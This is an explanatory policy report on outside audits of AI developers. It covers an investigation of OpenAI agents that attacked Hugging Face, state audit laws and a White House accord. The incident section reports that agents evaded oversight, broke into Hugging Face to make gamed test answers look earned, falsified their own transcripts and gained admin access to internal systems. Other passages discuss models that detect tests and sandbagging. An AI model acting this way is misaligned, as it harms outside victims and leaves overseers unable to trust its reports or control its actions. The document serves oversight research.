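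That comparison is fair for trade secrets but less so for theft by a foreign government, which could target a small audit firm because its defences are weaker. Keeping the weights on the company's own machines removes most of that risk. Engineers have also tried hardware that hides the auditor's tests from the company and the company's model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK institute took part in one trial, but it covered only small models that no customer used.

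### Immature tests and models that notice them

Until the field agrees on a standard, auditors will often have to measure a company against its own policies, even if those policies commit it to very little. Rigid criteria could reduce audits to paperwork, while vague ones would let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the goals of audits to stay fixed while the methods change with the technology.

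Waiting for the science to mature has drawbacks too, since developers are already releasing models based on the same immature tests. Auditing games, in which auditors search for planted faults, at least let researchers measure how often auditors are wrong. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave recognisable traces inside a model. They may also be harder to find when someone has designed them to fool auditors.

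Models that behave differently when tested are the most difficult problem, because better access does not reliably solve it. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to plan very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Auditors will need evidence that does not depend on a model's cooperation, such as records of computing use, incident reports and interviews with staff. Only the company can provide these.

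## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Unlike an auditor, someone investigating an incident already knows that something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test evaded the company's oversight and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About a week later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. The researchers and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

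### The terms

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
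6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

METR had already proposed versions of the first six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July, was also out of scope.

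The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its full chain of thought, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not fetch it themselves, and they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to that model and said its own researchers could not use it either.

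METR took no fee, as is its policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators used the credits to analyse the evidence and estimate that they spent about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. Amodei later proposed a narrower right for Anthropic, which would not let it remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases. The first page states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. One marked cut removed information about how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which might have helped to explain its behaviour.

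### Measuring what was missing

The investigation was originally planned as a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more, and the full record of messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They proposed a much broader set of data, but said they would continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would take too long.

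During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 messages at random, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one, but found only three. Fifteen messages is a small sample, but OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

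OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It selected these with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. When they repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more only to an agent. They estimate that the transcripts they ended up with cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main communication channel.

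If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, their report would have relied on a minority of the evidence, selected by the company under investigation. They would also have missed that agents had falsified some of the transcripts, one of their main findings, which they discovered only on the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming a gap in its own data and then largely filling it.

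### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's report covers much more. It traces the agents' misconduct back to the spring, describes the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and lists the company's remedies. OpenAI also admitted that it could have responded to some early signals sooner. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff linked it to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call team decided there was no need to stop the test. The outside investigators' terms kept them from judging that decision.

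The outside investigators examined a single week in more depth. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

Wijk and colleagues' most important correction was to OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and mainly wanted information from Hugging Face about the automatic scorer so that they could make those answers look properly earned. Platformer acknowledges in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it had repeated the earlier explanation since July. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better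 might stop an agent that wants to steal them, but would do little about one that wants to deceive whoever marks its work.

The two reports also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the discrepancy.

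The reports agree that impossible tasks helped to cause the incident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30% to 40%. OpenAI had added the question of whether impossible tasks played a role, and the answer puts some of the blame on a test that other people wrote. But OpenAI also published evidence that reflects badly on itself, including that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. No outsider has checked its account of the training, or its claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

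Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, but Wijk and colleagues described the instructions. OpenAI told the agents to solve each task by one specified method and warned them that any other method would count as a failure.

### False records and an unreliable reader

All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials. They saw no more ambitious attempts, which they would have expected if any agent had falsified its record on a large scale. But a successful forgery would be hard to notice, and their search missed some cases they knew about from other evidence, so the true share of falsified transcripts is probably somewhat above 7%.

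The amount of text was a bigger problem. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, or fragments of text. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and once reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review. Its summary of one plainly deceptive act did not make clear that the act was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review,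 its response suggested that the first had made the act sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the act.

The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. A rival company's model would have had less in common with the agents, but OpenAI would have been reluctant to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided both problems.

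These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Sol's choice of anecdotes could easily have made the agents look better, or better organised, than they were. The conclusion about motive is safer, because many agents stated their motive outright and the investigators read some of those passages themselves. They could do this only because the agents' chains of thought were still fairly monitorable.

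### Was it independent?

Critics of the arrangement say that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation without undergoing one, because it chose the dates, could edit the result and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. They also say that three people with six days on site were too few for an incident of this size, and that without the main model, the investigators could not test what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances.

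The most serious complaint is about the dates the investigation covered. Agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems between 13 and 19 July, and the investigators could not look into it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer quotes, argued that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having set up lasting copies of themselves inside the company, or even having copied their weights elsewhere. Patel doubted that this had happened. An outside investigator with a few more days and a wider remit might have been able to say with some authority that it had not.

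The investigators concede part of the criticism. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from admitting outsiders after a serious incident. They write in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

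In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice and shared far more data than it had at first. Platformer points out that it did all this voluntarily. The investigators describe its staff as forthcoming and call the investigation an excellent precedent. If OpenAI had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts.

This shows that OpenAI did more than it had to, but the investigators still depended on its goodwill. The best evidence that they kept their judgement is that they publicly contradicted OpenAI on the motive and disclosed their own worries about its influence. Within days of publication, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and a week later Greenblatt attacked the reported design of OpenAI's next model.

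The investigation's scope protected OpenAI more than the redactions did. Unlike auditors under the January proposal, the investigators could not widen the scope, so they could not ask whether OpenAI had been careless. On that question, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own admissions.

### METR's call for routine investigations

METR had described a much more thorough inquiry in July, before its staff arrived at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of cases where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. METR also wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth.

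A root-cause investigation would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Investigators might search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct and check whether the developer had rewarded it. They could then train a model without those examples to see whether the behaviour disappeared. They would also judge whether the developer's planned remedies dealt with the cause. The August investigation gave them only some of the access this would take:

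| METR's request | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A little over 90% of the relevant activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins in training were out of scope |
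| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can come first to establish basic facts quickly. By that standard, the August investigation was a reasonable first stage, but OpenAI has not committed to a second.

Investigators could protect trade secrets in the training data by running their searches on the company's premises and taking away only the results, which is close to how they worked in August. The number of cases is a harder problem, because METR had documented 44 incidents across several companies by May 2026 and nobody could investigate all of them in this depth. Somebody has to decide which are serious, and if the developer decides, it can keep outsiders away from the ones that embarrass it most.

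### An investigator that does not need an invitation

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, arguing that only luck had limited the harm so far. The agency would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. Like the Board, it could use subpoenas to force companies to hand over evidence.

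The Board's only job is to find out why accidents happen and recommend changes. It cannot fine anyone or order an airline to do anything, and it is separate from the agency that regulates aviation. Congress has also barred the use of the Board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so that its investigations do not become disputes over who pays.

The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in an investigation because they know the aircraft best. They help gather facts and may submit their own views on the cause, but the Board's staff do the analysis and the Board decides what to conclude. The companies' involvement creates a conflict of interest, since the manufacturer may know that its own part failed, but the Board can at least demand records that a company does not volunteer.

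Under a similar system, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained the data in August, since nobody else understood it as well. But the agency would have chosen the dates and questions, and it could also have investigated the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It could have required OpenAI to let investigators run the main model under secure conditions. OpenAI sensibly locked that model away to contain it, but this also kept investigators from examining the most important evidence.

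Several officials are already using powers of their own. In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken the law and must keep its records (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In October, federal officials sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

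The main reason to create a new agency when so many officials can already demand answers is that most of those officials want to know whether somebody broke the law. *Feds Subpoena AI Firms Over Safety Concerns* (News Radio 96.7, 2026) reports that the federal subpoenas seek evidence for possible litigation. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to let its lawyers answer, and to answer no more than the question requires. The researchers who spoke freely to METR in August might have said much less to a prosecutor. Also, few of these offices are likely to employ people who can interpret a thousand transcripts of an AI agent's reasoning.

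The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, whereas some of these agents tampered with the record of their own actions. An AI investigator would need rules that specify what developers must record and require them to store those records where agents cannot reach them. It would also need to work faster than the Board, which often takes a year or more to publish its final report on a major crash. The Board's preliminary reports, usually published within about a month, would be a better model for AI.

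An investigator must also learn that an incident has happened, and misconduct by software is much easier to hide than a plane crash. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents. According to KQED, however, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. If agents attack only their developer's systems, there is no outside victim to announce the attack.

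## California and Illinois write AI auditors into law

OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. In 2026, two US states passed laws that aim to make outside checks less dependent on a developer's goodwill. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, while California will certify auditors but not require anyone to hire one.

### What California will certify

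Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of choosing independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how it will choose among them, and when it will suspend an approved organisation. The statute sets no date for the first approval, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the 2028 date as a deadline for certifying organisations.

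Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay market rates for the assessment, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

The law covers all kinds of AI, so an approved organisation could assess hiring software as well as a frontier model. The law is less clear about unreleased models. Stan describes a framework for testing frontier models before release, but the statute's criteria refer to a system or model "in operation". Internal use might count as operation, which would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where a research model powered most of the agents.

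Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Approved organisations must report to the state each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding or governance, but the law does not require anyone to publish audit findings.

A developer that pays for an audit gets some help in court. If somebody sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Read literally, this clause concerns whether such an audit took place, not how well the system performed, and does not require a state-approved auditor. The plaintiff's lawyer would presumably still ask to see the results.

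Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the bill creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits. Auditors will therefore have to register to do business, and may also seek approval under SB 813 as a mark of expertise.

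The effect of that ban depends on what counts as an audit. Nobody commissioned ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, and a law that required journalists to register before doing such work would be harmful. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts audits on behalf of a third party, so ProPublica would probably not have to register if the state applies the same definition to the register.

### The legal shield that the bill lost

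SB 813 began as a much better deal for developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Axios' *Bill spotlight* described the original idea as giving companies some legal immunity if they proved they were following safety standards. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill changed:

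| Version | Who would choose the private verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | The state attorney general, for three years at a time | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No presumption |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

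The presumption in the original bill was rebuttable, so an injured person could still win by proving that the developer had been careless. But developers hold most of the evidence about how they test their models. Glenn Rodríguez knew that one of the answers behind his COMPAS score was wrong but could not show how much it affected the score. Someone injured by a certified AI system might face the same difficulty, in a court already inclined to believe the developer.

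Supporters of the shield reasonably reply that few companies will volunteer for scrutiny that doesn't benefit them. In Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Fathom's representative listed three rewards for seeking verification: clearer liability, eligibility for insurance and an advantage in the market. The enacted law greatly weakens the first reward, so California's approved verifiers may have few clients.

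Even so, legislators were right to drop the presumption. It would have made sense only if certified systems were reliably safer, which nobody has shown. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, auditors who spent weeks on five models did no better than chance. A legislature can strengthen the reward for certification later, once certificates have a verifiable record.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, thinks even the weaker clause goes too far. It told McNerney in August that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard or how a court should decide which one applies. It expected companies to buy audits defensively, which would make a voluntary scheme close to compulsory. It wanted the law to prohibit using the lack of an audit to establish negligence. The enacted law partly meets this request, since failing to meet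 a standard does not by itself make a company liable. But a jury might still count the lack of an audit against a developer.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text one chamber sends to the other), requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These companies train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. They must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. New York State had required only a single audit, when a developer first became large enough, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

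Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the dangers of models it uses internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met related duties, such as publishing a summary of its risk assessments for each new model. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

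The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

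The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the unredacted material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require auditors to read it on the premises and take no notes.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people involved in the audit and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials can see the report on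 request, but their copy is also redacted.

A developer in Illinois breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, whereas New York City's hiring law lets an employer publish a terrible audit result and carry on as before. The Illinois penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins, 2026). For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the larger deterrent.

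The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that the developer writes much of the standard. A company can reduce its risk of a bad audit by promising less, although it must cover ten topics and publish a justification whenever it materially changes its framework. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York State's law, argues that outsiders need to check compliance, repeat the developer's tests of what its model can do, try to break its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

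The compliance check is the only task Illinois clearly requires. An ambitious auditor might use the ban on misleading statements to justify the second task, since it is hard to know whether a published risk assessment is misleading without repeating some of the tests. The audit duty does not require auditors to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

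The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, names Virginia as the third state to lay the groundwork for such audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the question and recommend how a state agency could license independent verification organisations, but it does not create any auditors itself. The coalition hopes for a licensing bill in early 2027.

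Connecticut has arguably done more. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five of these organisations in a multi-year pilot. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The pilot could provide some evidence on whether such legal rewards attract careful developers or mainly those that expect to be sued.

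### Why license private verifiers?

The idea behind SB 813 comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance". Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the state sets safety outcomes and licensed private organisations compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them.

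Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance go out of date. Specialist private bodies are closer to the technology and can change their tests as it changes. Competition should push them to improve, and the state can withdraw a body's licence if it does poor work.

The argument about speed is convincing. California gave its agency almost 16 months to write criteria, while OpenAI took less than eleven weeks to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2. A verifier could revise its methods within days of a release and report the change to the agency later. But a public body can also employ specialists, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, so the need for flexible experts does not by itself justify using private ones.

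Before California enacted its law, amendments on 24 August removed the provisions under which the state would have developed safety standards. The agency's working groups will help identify existing standards, but the state has not decided what outcomes a verifier should look for. If each organisation proposes its own tests and largely its own standard, two certificates could mean quite different things.

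### Competing to be lenient

LawAI argues that this certification model has a design flaw, because developers usually choose and pay their certifiers. Suppose two verifiers charge the same fee, but one rejects four applicants in ten and the other rejects one in ten. A developer that mainly wants the certificate will pick the second. The stricter verifier then has to relax its standards or lose business, so competition lowers standards when it was supposed to raise them.

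California and Illinois both ban paying auditors based on the result of the audit. This prevents a crude form of bribery, but an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will bring another contract next year. With so few companies above the Illinois threshold, losing one client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds similar gaps in the rules evaluators have written for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard on independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman objects that it does not cover recent employment at a developer or a pending job offer, and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, which might reveal a job offer but would not remove the temptation to favour the developer.

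Fathom describes one policy framework that calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. California has adopted licensing, and its agency must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend an organisation. Neither state has adopted pooled funding. Using several auditors would be another safeguard, but neither state requires more than one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to admit multiple evaluators and let them share how their conclusions differ. A developer would find it harder to rely on one lenient report if a stricter one appeared beside it.

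LawAI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it approves a dangerous company too readily, whereas a lenient verifier may lose nothing. However, an article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers struggle to cover frontier AI because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. If so, insurance would still need verifiers, though insurers might choose them. Insurers also have limited capital, so they would have less reason to worry about losses beyond what they could pay.

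### Small firms and a small profession

Compulsory audits can burden small firms, which have less revenue to cover the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. A start-up with $3 million in revenue would spend at least a tenth of it on one audit. For a company just above the Illinois threshold, a $600,000 audit would take only 0.12% of revenue.

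The cost objection is therefore weak against the Illinois law. However, because the threshold is based on revenue, a well-funded company could train a dangerous model before earning much and avoid the audit. In California, small firms have more reason to worry if courts or customers start to expect audits. To limit duplication, the law lets organisations reuse work done for similar requirements where practicable.

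The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the law requires an audit from "a profession that does not exist". Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but not for the safety of frontier models. The Business Software Alliance makes a similar complaint about California, where an applicant needs no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods.

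Panellists at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* said that independent assessors already exist and are evaluating AI systems in use, but called the field "dramatically under-resourced". Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. The Fortune article predicts that a legal mandate will solve this by attracting engineers, cybersecurity researchers and eventually insurers to the work.

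A mandate would probably create auditors, as New York City's law created business for firms that sell bias audits, but not necessarily good ones. Many of the audits published under that law had potential violations. Illinois has some advantages. It needs only a few audits a year, it allowed about 18 months to prepare, and checking whether a company followed its written procedures resembles what auditors in other fields already do.

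The Business Software Alliance wants to wait for international standards and meanwhile rely on risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. The group is right that California set up a scheme for approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit. But its alternative includes no external check. Amsterdam's Smart Check had three impact assessments, and its bias still reversed direction in the live trial.

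### How the laws measure up

A report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) recommends matching an assessment's independence to its purpose. In Illinois, the purpose is to find out whether a company is controlling risks that could kill dozens of people, so the auditor should be very independent. The ban on financial interests is a good start, but the developer still chooses who examines it. California's rules are similar, except that a developer can also choose not to be examined.

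CDT also wants the right degree of specificity, because a narrow question can make it easier to hold someone accountable but should not displace broader inquiry. Illinois does well on accountability, since each finding relates to a legal duty, but badly on breadth, since a company could pass by faithfully following a poor framework. California allows broader assessments but does not ensure that any take place.

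Another criterion is **disclosure of methods**, including the assumptions behind an assessment and the version of the system examined. Illinois audit reports must describe their methods and the information reviewed, but the law doesn't explicitly require them to state assumptions or versions. It should, because a developer might replace a model several times between annual audits. California requires approved organisations to summarise their methods for the state once a year, which reveals little about any particular audit.

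In September 2026, CDT warned that a badly designed audit scheme could miss the most important ways risks arise. Illinois helps address this by requiring companies' frameworks to cover the internal use of frontier models, including models that get around oversight. An auditor could therefore examine how a company handled the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. California's law refers to systems "in operation," so it is less clear whether it covers internal use.

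Illinois's law covers the harms that most affect people much less well than California's. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant or investigating a welfare recipient will never meet the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk. California's verifiers could assess the software used in such decisions, but only if someone requests an assessment, and a company that suspects its software is biased has little reason to request one.

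CDT's warning about schemes that protect companies more than people fits the original SB 813 better than the enacted version. Illinois gives audited developers no special protection in court, although redactions could hide embarrassing findings if nobody challenges the reasons given for them.

Both laws also depend on reliable measurement. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. This somewhat favours the limited audit that Illinois chose, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether managers read the results before a release, even while researchers disagree about what those tests prove.

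## The White House accord and the question of who pays the auditor

Illinois law gives the largest AI developers until 2028 to hire an outside auditor. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire one by 31 December 2026, but they face no penalty if they don't. Each company will choose its own auditor.

### What the companies promised

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order from the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general. The document is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy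 frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
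4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Only the third layer is external verification. Independent directors can be useful because an auditor can report to them instead of to the managers who built the model, but they still answer to the company's shareholders.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties now but leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

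### Deadlines without definitions

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a list after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the new deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
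| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. Oddly, companies must also hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. An auditor hired early could point out gaps in a draft, which might be useful, but could also end up judging standards it had helped to write.

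The accord does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, does not explain what independence requires and has no rules on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, and some of the remedies she wants, such as accreditation and minimum qualifications, would help established firms like hers. But her description of the gap is accurate.

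Desai would also have assessors disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and undergo independent quality reviews. These rules are sensible, but under them a developer could still pick the firm it expected to be most lenient.

### The case for a voluntary scheme

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, each will have an auditor about three months after signing. Congress is unlikely to act that quickly. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI legislation "elusive" and said technological progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

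A voluntary scheme is also easier to change. If auditors find in February that a test is useless, the companies can replace it in March, whereas a test written into a statute might stay in place for years. Legislators could also learn from the accord which audits are worth requiring. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a positive step in many ways but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

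Supporters of self-regulation also worry about China. American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so any rule that delayed American models could help China catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the White House meeting that the companies needed to "win safely". This argument has some force against requiring official approval before a model is released, but much less against auditing a company's controls, which can go on while the company keeps working. The fee would not hold these companies back either, since even the most thorough audits Brundage and colleagues proposed would cost several million dollars a year.

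Trump offered a different reason for relying on the companies, telling reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. The auditing games support him to some extent. But he had just signed an accord that calls for an external auditor, and hiring one won't achieve much if outsiders can't understand the models.

### Why critics doubt it

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

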